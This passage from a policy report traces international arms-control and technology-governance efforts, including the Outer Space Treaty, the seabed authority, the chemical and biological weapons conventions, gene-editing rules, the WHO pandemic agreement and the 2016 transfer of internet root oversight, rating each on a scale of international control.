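A much narrower agreement succeeded. In October 1963 the General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which both superpowers had said they did not intend to do. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, made this binding. All the leading space powers, including China, have joined the treaty, and its rules are the same for all of them.

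| | What the treaty bans | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | Conventional weapons, spy satellites, anti-satellite weapons, and nuclear missiles that only pass through space |
| The Moon and other celestial bodies | All weapons tests, military bases and manoeuvres, and claims of national sovereignty | Soldiers doing peaceful research, and, on a disputed reading, mining |

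The Soviet Union soon tested the treaty's limits by developing a missile that went into low orbit and came down before completing a full circuit. In November 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the Soviet programme and said that it did not break the treaty.

The treaty provides for almost no verification. States must open their stations on the Moon to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. The treaty does not provide for inspecting satellites, so each government relies on its own radar and telescopes, which can track an object in orbit but cannot easily reveal what is inside it.

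This is level 2, and both superpowers accepted it because they gave up little. A bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than a missile in a silo, and each side would have had to respond to the other's deployments. Chesterman reviews a different explanation by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, who credits American presidents with balancing defence against ideals of cooperation. Their leadership helped with the timing, but the same presidents kept every military use of space they valued.

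The gaps in the Outer Space Treaty now matter more. In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Two months later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In May 2025 President Trump announced the details of Golden Dome, a missile defence that would include interceptors in space. The treaty allows such interceptors if they carry no nuclear warheads.

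### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to claim the Moon but does not specify who may sell resources mined there. The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979, was meant to settle this. It declares the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind", and its parties promise to set up an international regime for mining once mining is about to become feasible. The regime would share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries.

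The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications and entered into force in 1984. No country that has launched people into space on its own rockets has joined. In the United States, space enthusiasts lobbied the Senate against it, and the government never signed. Saudi Arabia withdrew effective January 2024, leaving 17 parties, most of which cannot reach the Moon. The promised regime for mining does not exist, so on that subject the agreement is a level 1 commitment to negotiate later.

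The United States has since built support for the opposite approach. A 2015 law lets American citizens own the resources they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, which eight governments signed in October 2020, state that extraction is not in itself a claim of sovereignty, and allow temporary "safety zones" around operations. About 60 governments had signed by early 2026. The Accords are voluntary, so they are also at level 1, and they create no international body. Several parties to the Moon Agreement, including Australia and the Netherlands, have also signed the Accords. China and Russia have not, and plan a lunar base of their own.

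The Accords spread faster than the Moon Agreement because signing them brought a country closer to an American programme that was going to the Moon, while the Agreement offered a share of future profits that its parties had no means of earning.

### Intelsat

Joint ownership did work for communications satellites. In August 1964 eleven governments set up Intelsat to own and run a worldwide satellite system. Member countries, usually through their telephone companies, bought shares roughly in proportion to their use of the system, paid for the satellites, and received a return on their money. Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and its network carried the Moon landing to television viewers around the world in 1969.

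Of the founding members, only the United States could launch a communications satellite system, but it could not profit from satellites alone. A telephone call needs a ground station at each end, and in most countries a state monopoly decided who could connect. Sharing ownership brought those monopolies into the system. The Americans protected their lead through their company, Comsat, which started with 61 per cent of the shares and managed the system. Other members resented this, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes.

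The Soviet Union set up a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat's members had promised to consult Intelsat before using any other international system that might harm it economically. In 1984 President Reagan decided that competing private systems were in the American national interest. Fibre-optic cables under the Atlantic took much of the telephone traffic from 1988. Congress passed a law in 2000 to privatise Intelsat, which became a company in July 2001. A small intergovernmental body remains to see that the company keeps serving poor and remote countries. Intelsat went through bankruptcy between 2020 and 2022, and the Luxembourg company SES bought it in July 2025.

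Intelsat was formally at level 4, since an international body owned and operated the technology. But the service was profitable, and no government saw its satellites as a threat. The arrangement lasted as long as its largest member wanted a single system.

### The International Seabed Authority

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned the General Assembly that technically advanced countries might divide the ocean floor and its minerals among themselves. He proposed that an international agency hold the seabed for everyone. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created such an agency, the International Seabed Authority (ISA), for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Under the convention, nobody may mine there without a contract from the ISA.

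To explore for metal-rich nodules, a company or state backed by a member government offers the Authority an area large enough for two mining operations. The Authority gives it one half and keeps the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. Of all the bodies governments have created, the Authority is the closest to the licensing body in the 1946 atomic plan.

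States could agree on the seabed regime because nobody was mining. The Law of the Sea convention was also a package that gave naval powers rights of passage and coastal states control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Even so, the Reagan administration refused to sign, mainly because of the mining rules. Industrial countries stayed out until a second agreement, in 1994, changed those rules. It removed compulsory technology transfer and production limits, required the Enterprise, the Authority's mining company, to begin through joint ventures, and let groups of states with major interests block decisions of the Authority's council. It also reserved a council seat for the United States, which signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified the convention.

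The ISA has since issued about thirty exploration contracts but none for commercial mining. In 2021 the Pacific state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the council two years to finish its mining rules. The council missed the July 2023 deadline, and its 2025 meetings also ended without agreed rules. Nearly forty governments want a pause or moratorium on mining because so little is known about the damage to life on the sea floor.

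On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. Days later the American arm of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose other subsidiaries hold contracts with the International Seabed Authority (ISA), applied for a permit. The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state may lawfully act alone on the international seabed. American officials reply that the United States never accepted the ISA's monopoly. In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, combined its exploration and mining applications into a single procedure, which shortens the permit process.

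The Authority cannot stop a mining ship. Its members can refuse to recognise title to the metal or act against companies under their jurisdiction. Whether they do so will determine how effective the Authority's licensing power is against a state that has not joined.

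## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and genetic engineering

Chemical weapons are the only major weapons that the leading states have given up under international inspection. Inspectors from the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency, watched the United States and Russia destroy their stocks, and they still visit chemical plants in both countries. No international inspectors check for biological weapons, although governments first banned both kinds of weapon together.

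The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war. It did not ban making or keeping either weapon, and many governments joined on condition that they could reply in kind if attacked. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975.

### The biological ban of 1972

Diplomats in Geneva treated biological and chemical weapons as one subject until 1968, when the British government proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought that germs acted too slowly and unpredictably for the battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Chemical weapons were harder to give up because both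 superpowers had large stocks and could not agree on how to verify a ban. The Soviet government accepted separate treaties in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same culture can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what its owner intends. A government that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The American government accepted these weak terms because it had already decided that it did not need biological weapons.

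The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official copies. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected a violation but had no right to send inspectors.

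A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that there had been an offensive programme. Russian diplomats still told the tainted-meat story in later negotiations, according to Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation at those talks (*The BWC Protocol*, 2004).

### How chemical inspection works

The chemical talks took another twenty years. In April 1984 the American vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty that would have let inspectors into almost any site at short notice. Many American officials expected the Soviet government to refuse. When it accepted the principle in 1987, American military and intelligence officials began to worry about their own secrets, and in 1991 the United States asked for weaker rules. By then Iraq had used gas against Iran and killed thousands of people in the Kurdish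 town of Halabja. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

Each government must declare any chemical weapons it has and the factories that made them, then destroy both while inspectors watch. It must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a general category for the rest of the industry.

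| Category | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection. |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | Inspectors can visit larger plants at 48 hours' notice. |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Inspectors can visit larger plants at 120 hours' notice. |
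| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Inspectors can visit plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year, also at 120 hours' notice. |

The OPCW carries out about 240 of these routine inspections a year. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration, look at the vessels and pipework, and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they do not try to account for every kilogram, because the industry handles far too much material.

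Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and that country cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, so no great power has a veto. The inspected government may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit which rooms the inspectors see, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

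No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how it knew about the suspected site, and it could expect a request in return. If the inspectors arrived too late to find evidence, a clean report would help the violator. The power to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody knows how well it would work.

Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The convention set a deadline of 2007 for destroying them, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, after long disputes with communities that did not want incinerators nearby. By then every declared stockpile was gone, eleven years after the extended deadline. The convention's rules were the same for the leading states as for everyone else, so, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it is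 at level 3 for all its parties.

### Syria and other violations

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in suburbs of Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using chlorine and sarin. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible. OPCW members set up their own team the next year, and it blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In April 2021 the members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

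Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited inspectors in. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). On 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first missile from the old programme (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). Syria had kept these weapons through more than ten years of OPCW membership and repeated inspections.

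Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent, Novichok, against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, and several governments blamed Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denied both accusations. OPCW laboratories have since found CS, a riot-control gas, in samples from the front line in Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS but bans its use as a method of warfare. In 2023 Russia won too few votes to keep its seat on the OPCW council.

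These cases are serious, but they involve much smaller quantities than Cold War stockpiles. Inspection has worked well for removing large arsenals that their owners were willing to give up, but much less well against a government that wants to keep a small one.

### Why the biological talks failed in 2001

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the exposure of the Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes led many governments to want inspections for biological weapons too. The United States blocked negotiations in 1991 because it thought no international body could verify the ban. President Bill Clinton's administration had the same doubts but decided that an imperfect agreement could still deter cheating. Talks began in 1995. In March 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text with declarations of some facilities, visits to a random selection of them, and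 investigations of suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text of the biological weapons protocol and said that no changes could make it work. International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives his reasons, most of which concern the differences between biology and chemistry.

Chemical plants are fairly easy to recognise. Companies make the ingredients of nerve agents at a limited number of sites, which need special equipment because the ingredients are so toxic and corrosive. Leaving such a plant out of a country's declaration is suspicious in itself, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the American plan of 1946. By contrast, Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant biological facilities, and that the list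 kept changing. Governments would therefore declare an almost random set of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent to have much effect, whereas Ward writes that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people in a city. Equipment in a single room could produce that much. Since bacteria multiply, a government could keep a small culture instead of a stockpile and grow the rest in an ordinary factory within days. Inspectors cannot keep accounts of such a material as they do for plutonium.

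The two industries also took different positions. Chemical companies advised the negotiators, hosted trial inspections and lobbied the US Senate to ratify the convention, partly because it restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. American drug companies opposed routine visits. Their most valuable secrets are often strains and production methods, and Mahley argued that competitors could work out how much a company expected to sell even from the size of a plant. He also feared that visits would expose American biodefence research, the largest such programme that any country at the talks had described.

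Military value affected the two treaties differently. By 1990 both superpowers thought they could do without chemical weapons, but each still had tens of thousands of tonnes and wanted the other's destroyed. The United States had given up its biological weapons two decades earlier, so a protocol could benefit it only by helping to catch other countries' violations, which it did not expect a protocol to do.

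Mahley's technical argument is strong for a small, well-hidden programme, but the programmes that had alarmed governments were large. The Soviet programme filled whole factories. Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use, which helped UN inspectors expose its programme in 1995. A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks could have brought inspectors to Sverdlovsk in 1979. James Leonard, who had negotiated the 1972 convention for the United States, acknowledged the draft's flaws but told Congress that finishing it would serve American interests, according to the summary published with Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*.

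It is less clear whether the talks would have succeeded without the American rejection. Pearson, Dando and Sims write in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that over 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part wanted to use Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement. Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted to define quantities of germs that a state could hold without suspicion, and opposed investigations of disease outbreaks. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted international rules to replace Western export controls. In May 2001 a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to go back to the older draft, which was full of disputed passages.

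Ward had an interest in defending the American delegation, but the demands he describes are in the conference papers. The negotiators worked by consensus, so a few determined governments could have blocked the protocol or weakened it badly. Still, most delegations had moved towards Tóth's text by July, and the Americans ended the chance to find out how far the others would go. Rissanen (2001) reported on the day, in *United States Rejects Protocol*, that the Americans also refused to negotiate further on an agreement of this kind.

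### The working group since 2022

For the next twenty-one years governments discussed the ban on biological weapons without negotiating on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is a day-by-day account of the group's August 2026 meeting. By the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of their final report. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference is due to consider the results in 2027.

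The draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to help poorer countries with peaceful uses of biology. The advisory body would have many developments to review. The group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by mentioning reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature.

The draft would only set up another group to continue discussing verification. Delegates have argued over whether that group may consider legally binding arrangements, a phrase the United States has questioned. Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the text, and because the report needs consensus, either could block it. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the old dispute over export controls also continues. The Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that the process "risks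 imploding" if December's session fails. Even if the session succeeds, the convention will still be at level 2, more than fifty years after governments signed it.

CBW Events argues that the convention still deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. The convention probably helped make them disreputable. But most armies had little use for a weapon that acts slowly and can infect their own side, so they might have avoided it even without a treaty.

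### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

In July 1974 a committee led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. The committee feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

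The Asilomar scientists expected national bodies, rather than an international one, to write codes of practice, and asked researchers to follow the meeting's recommendations until then. Others wanted or expected stricter government control. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer suggested confining genetic engineering research to a few high-security sites, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a federal commission to regulate it, and in 1978 the European Commission proposed a law requiring scientists to get permission in advance.

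The Asilomar forecast was more accurate. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound only institutions receiving federal money for recombinant DNA research. Britain set up its own advisory group, and other countries adapted the American or British rules. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. Experiments then suggested that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared, so the NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. The European Commission's proposal became a non-binding recommendation in 1982.

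This was quick and fairly consistent across countries, because scientists who wanted grants and publications had good reason to comply. But no international body enforced it. The first binding worldwide agreement on genetic engineering was the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in 2000. It covers trade in living modified organisms, such as seeds, and leaves laboratory research to each country. The United States, the largest grower of genetically modified crops, has not joined.

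### Human cloning and gene editing

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within a few years almost every government said it opposed cloning a human baby, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty to ban it. Agreement should have been easy, since no country had an industry or a weapon to protect.

The talks broke down over whether to ban cloning embryos for medical research. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban this as well as the cloning of babies, while Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted a treaty that banned only the cloning of babies and let each country decide about research. Supporters of the wider ban rejected the narrower one because they thought it would imply approval of research that destroyed embryos. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the subject.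 In March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, that called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The governments that disagreed with it continued to allow research on cloned embryos.

The next alarm came in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. The twins could pass the changes on to their own children. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on heritable editing, perhaps lasting five years. They proposed that each government commit voluntarily, rather than by treaty, and keep the right to decide for itself afterwards.

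In 2019 an expert committee set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) said it would be irresponsible for anyone to go ahead with such births for the time being. WHO also started a public registry of gene-editing trials. The committee's final reports, published in July 2021, recommended standards for national regulators and a way to report illegal or unsafe research, but WHO cannot punish a scientist or close a clinic. More than seventy countries prohibit heritable editing under their own rules. International control of heritable editing is at level 1.

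### The Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 led to more ambitious proposals. In March 2021 more than twenty heads of government called for a pandemic treaty and compared the moment to the founding of the UN system after 1945. Two months later an independent panel that WHO had commissioned recommended giving WHO power to visit outbreak sites at short notice and to publish what it knew without a government's consent. Those powers would have come close to level 3.

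WHO's member states adopted a much weaker Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. The day before, the Assembly's committee had approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The agreement denies WHO's staff any authority to change national laws or to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans. Parties would report to a regular conference, and there would be no inspectors. The United States sent no delegates to the Assembly, as Pharmaceutical Technology noted, and left WHO in January 2026.

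The negotiators also postponed the hardest question, which was how to share pathogens and the products developed from them. Governments want to know quickly about dangerous pathogens found in other countries, and the countries that supply samples and genetic sequences want a fair share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Under the agreement, participating drug companies would give WHO access to about 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic. An annex is supposed to settle the terms, and under the resolution in the World Health Assembly's *WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025), countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex.

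The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the Assembly gave them another year (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*). In November the African countries were still insisting that nobody should get access to pathogens without a matching commitment to share benefits. They want samples and data to stay under national or regional control, and they want manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before using them (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Some other governments reply that companies can often get the genetic sequences anyway, which weakens the suppliers' bargaining position but also makes the suppliers more reluctant to share without a contract.

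WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* announced the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target for finalizing the annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, at level 2.

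## The internet: the expected transfer to the United Nations

In the early 2000s, many diplomats wanted the UN or one of its agencies to take over the one part of the internet that a single government, the United States, supervised. Some of them expected this to happen, as did some alarmed Americans. The American government gave up its role in 2016, but it handed the work to a private organisation and insisted that no group of governments should take its place.

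### The list at the top of the internet

The domain name system turns names that people can remember into the numbers that computers use. A computer looking up a French web address first checks a root server to find which machines handle names ending in .fr, then looks up the full name on those machines. All the root servers publish the same short list, called the root zone file. If someone deleted the entry for .fr, French addresses would stop working for most of the world within about two days, as other computers' stored copies expired.

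Since 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit, had managed this list under contract to the US Department of Commerce (*The U.N.'s Net Gambit*, The New Atlantis, 2006). ICANN checked each proposed change, the Department authorised it, and an American company, VeriSign, edited the list.

Sonbuchner (2015) reports in *Master of Your Domain* that many people involved in internet governance thought controlling the root amounted to controlling the whole internet. This was an exaggeration, because whoever edits the root list cannot read anyone's messages or remove a single page from a website. But the power to cut off a country was alarming enough. The Independent's *Battle for the web* described a scenario in which Washington punished France by deleting .fr, but called such a crude reprisal unimaginable. Governments on worse terms with Washington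 than France were less confident that it would never do this.

American power over the root also depended on the cooperation of the twelve organisations that ran the root servers, most of which had no contract obliging them to copy the official file. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the computer scientist who then looked after the list, asked the operators to copy it from his machine instead of the official one. Eight did so until an American official told Postel to stop.

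### Geneva and Tunis

Governments first argued over the root at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. They reached a stalemate in Geneva and asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to appoint a group to study the question. Its forty members came from governments, companies and civil society.

The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, but it could not agree on what should replace the United States' role and offered four models.

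| | Who would supervise the root | Role of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, to which ICANN would answer | Advisers |
| Model 2 | No new body, but perhaps a stronger committee of governments inside ICANN | Equal members of a discussion forum |
| Model 3 | An International Internet Council in which governments took the lead | Advisers |
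| Model 4 | A committee appointed by a government-led council, overseeing a reformed ICANN linked to the UN | Companies would lead the reformed ICANN, but only observe the council |

Under Model 1, the council would have approved additions to the root and deletions from it. This is close to level 4 on the control scale, although the root is an address list and not a dangerous technology. None of the models would have put governments in charge of day-to-day operations.

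China and Ghana were among the governments that wanted the UN involved. In transcripts that Declan McCullagh (2005) quoted, the Chinese delegate asked for sovereign states to settle internet policy jointly "in the U.N. framework". Annan denied that the UN wanted to take over the internet. In his Washington Post article *The U.N. Isn't a Threat to the Net* (2005), he wrote that the group's report did not represent the UN's views and that none of its models would create a new UN agency. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a council "anchored in the United Nations".

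In 1998 the American Commerce Department planned to hand over its role to the private sector by September 2000 at the latest. But in *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005), the Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, announced that the United States would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root.

In September 2005 the European Union surprised the last preparatory meeting by proposing a new arrangement under which governments would agree on the rules for the root. David Hendon, the British official who spoke for the EU, told the technology news site The Register that ICANN should come under international law instead of American law. He stressed that the EU did not want governments to run the internet.

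The proposal led McCarthy, a reporter for The Register, to write in *EU deal threatens end to US dominance of internet* that governments were "increasingly likely" to negotiate the United States out of control by 5pm on Friday 30 September. Hendon, who was negotiating, told McCarthy at about the same time that he personally thought a deal unlikely, and the deadline passed without one. By November most observers had become more cautious. techpartner.news' *Showdown looms over US Internet control* reported that few people expected the Tunis summit to settle the matter, and Hughes (2005), in *Governing the Internet*, doubted that the United States would lose, partly because other governments also opposed UN control.

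Delegates reached agreement in Tunis at 10.30 on the night before the summit opened. By then the American government had lobbied hard in Europe, where Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had written to the EU, and large technology companies had backed the existing arrangements. The agreed text, WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), asked Annan to convene an Internet Governance Forum, which would discuss policy and have "no oversight function". It recognised that private companies led the internet's day-to-day operations and that this had worked well. It also promised "enhanced cooperation", a term nobody defined, to governments that wanted more.

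ICANN's contract did not change. In *US wins net governance battle*, McCarthy still expected the shift to an international body, but now "at least five years down the line".

### Dubai, 2012

The next attempt came through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and telephone standards. Its members met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone traffic, written before the public used the internet.

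American officials thought other governments would use the revision to bring the internet under the ITU. They had some evidence. The Belfer Center's *Internet Governance* quotes the Russian government's transcript of a June 2011 meeting between Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, and the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré. Putin thanked Touré for his ideas, one of which, he said, was "establishing international control over the Internet" with the ITU's monitoring capabilities. Touré publicly called talk of a UN takeover "simply ridiculous".

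Robert McDowell, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, led the warnings. His later testimony to Congress, *Fighting for Internet Freedom* (McDowell, 2013), lists what governments had asked for and cites their submissions. Arab states, Russia and others wanted to widen the treaty's definitions to cover the internet and to give governments or the ITU a role in assigning names and addresses. Arab and African states wanted foreign phone companies to be able to charge websites for the traffic they sent. Before the conference, the Global Observatory (2012) had called the threat "widely exaggerated", though with a seed of truth.

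Very little of this reached the final treaty. The conference moved the proposals on payment for traffic into a non-binding resolution. The treaty, published in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), excludes the content of communications. One new article commits states to try to keep networks secure, and another commits them to "endeavour to take necessary measures" against unsolicited bulk messages.

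The most disputed text was a resolution on the growth of the internet, which repeated a line from Tunis that all governments should have an equal role in governing it. Touré had promised that the ITU would decide by consensus. But late one night the chairman asked for a show of name plates to get the "sense of the room" and then declared the resolution adopted, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012). The delegates also voted on a clause in the preamble recognising a right of states to telecommunication services. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, then announced that the United States could not sign the treaty (*US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT*).

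Of the 144 delegations entitled to vote, 89 signed, including Russia and China. The United States, the members of the European Union, Canada and Australia were among the 55 that did not, according to Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)*. Touré said the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those still offline (ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012)). CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints* (2012) noted that the countries that had not signed dominated the traffic.

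McDowell told Congress that an "89-55 vote" had given the ITU unprecedented authority over the internet and that Putin had largely achieved his goal. He was right that the ITU had broken its promise of consensus, but his other claims were wrong. The figures were the numbers of countries that did and did not sign the treaty, not votes for and against. The article he described as giving the ITU "policing powers" over spam addresses only governments and gives the ITU no powers. He also said the resolution instructed the secretary-general to play an active role in internet governance, but the instruction was to play an active role in developing broadband and "the multistakeholder model of the Internet", which was the model McDowell wanted to protect.

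The new treaty took effect in January 2015, only among the states that had accepted it (CTU's *The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs)* (2025)). Other states stayed under the 1988 text, which also governs relations between the two groups. In February 2025 an ITU expert group was still drafting a report on how to handle the two versions. The Dubai treaty is at level 2 for its parties, but the provisions that worried McDowell require so little that they would be hard to break.

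### The handover of 2016

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency collected internet traffic. Other governments became much less willing to trust the United States with the root. That October the heads of ICANN and the main technical organisations called for faster internationalisation of ICANN's work.

In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, but said it would not accept a proposal to replace it with "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution". The successor had to be multistakeholder, meaning that companies, engineers, users and governments would all take part. In June 2015 a Russian official was still demanding that the UN and the ITU lead (Interfax (2015)).

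The plan took two years to write. Republicans in Congress had forbidden the Department to spend money on the handover, but the ban lapsed at the end of September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz warned that the change would give Russia, China and Iran more power over the internet, and four states asked a federal court in Texas to stop it. The judge refused on 30 September, and the contract expired that night.

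The step in which the Department approved each change to the root simply disappeared. A new affiliate of ICANN processes the requests, and Verisign edits the file under a contract with ICANN. Since the Department could no longer threaten to award its contract to someone else, the people who wrote the plan gave other groups ways to discipline ICANN's board:

- Five groups inside ICANN together form the "Empowered Community". They represent the bodies that allocate internet addresses, the managers of country domains, the businesses and others concerned with domains such as .com, ordinary users, and governments.
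- These groups can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove directors. To dismiss the whole board, four of the five must agree and no more than one may object.
- Anyone whom a decision harms can take ICANN to an independent panel, which can rule that it broke its own bylaws. The ruling is binding, and a court can enforce it.
- The board can reject advice on which governments have reached consensus only with 60 per cent of its votes. But a single government's formal objection is enough to stop advice from counting as consensus, and governments cannot join in deciding when the other groups challenge the board for following their advice.

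Governments therefore have one voice among five, and even less say when their own advice is in dispute. In the ten years since, ICANN has not come under the control of Russia, China or any group of states.

ICANN's behaviour under pressure is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. Days after the Russian invasion of February 2022, the Ukrainian government asked it to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru. Other governments had once feared that Washington would impose this kind of disconnection. ICANN refused within the week, saying that it had to stay neutral and that its mission did not include punishing countries. American law still matters, however, because ICANN remains a Californian company. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to.

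The United States thus carried out its 1998 plan sixteen years late. McCarthy correctly forecast in 2005 that it would give up control and that this would take more than five years, but governments did not gain the control he expected. Forecasts that the UN or the ITU would take over were wrong, whether made in hope or in fear.

### Agreements on crime and conduct

Governments had more success with treaties about what people do on the internet. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001, requires its parties to criminalize hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, give their police powers to preserve and search data, and help each other with investigations. About eighty countries have joined, including the United States. Russia has not, partly because one article lets police obtain data stored in another country without that government's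 permission if someone with the legal right to disclose the data agrees.

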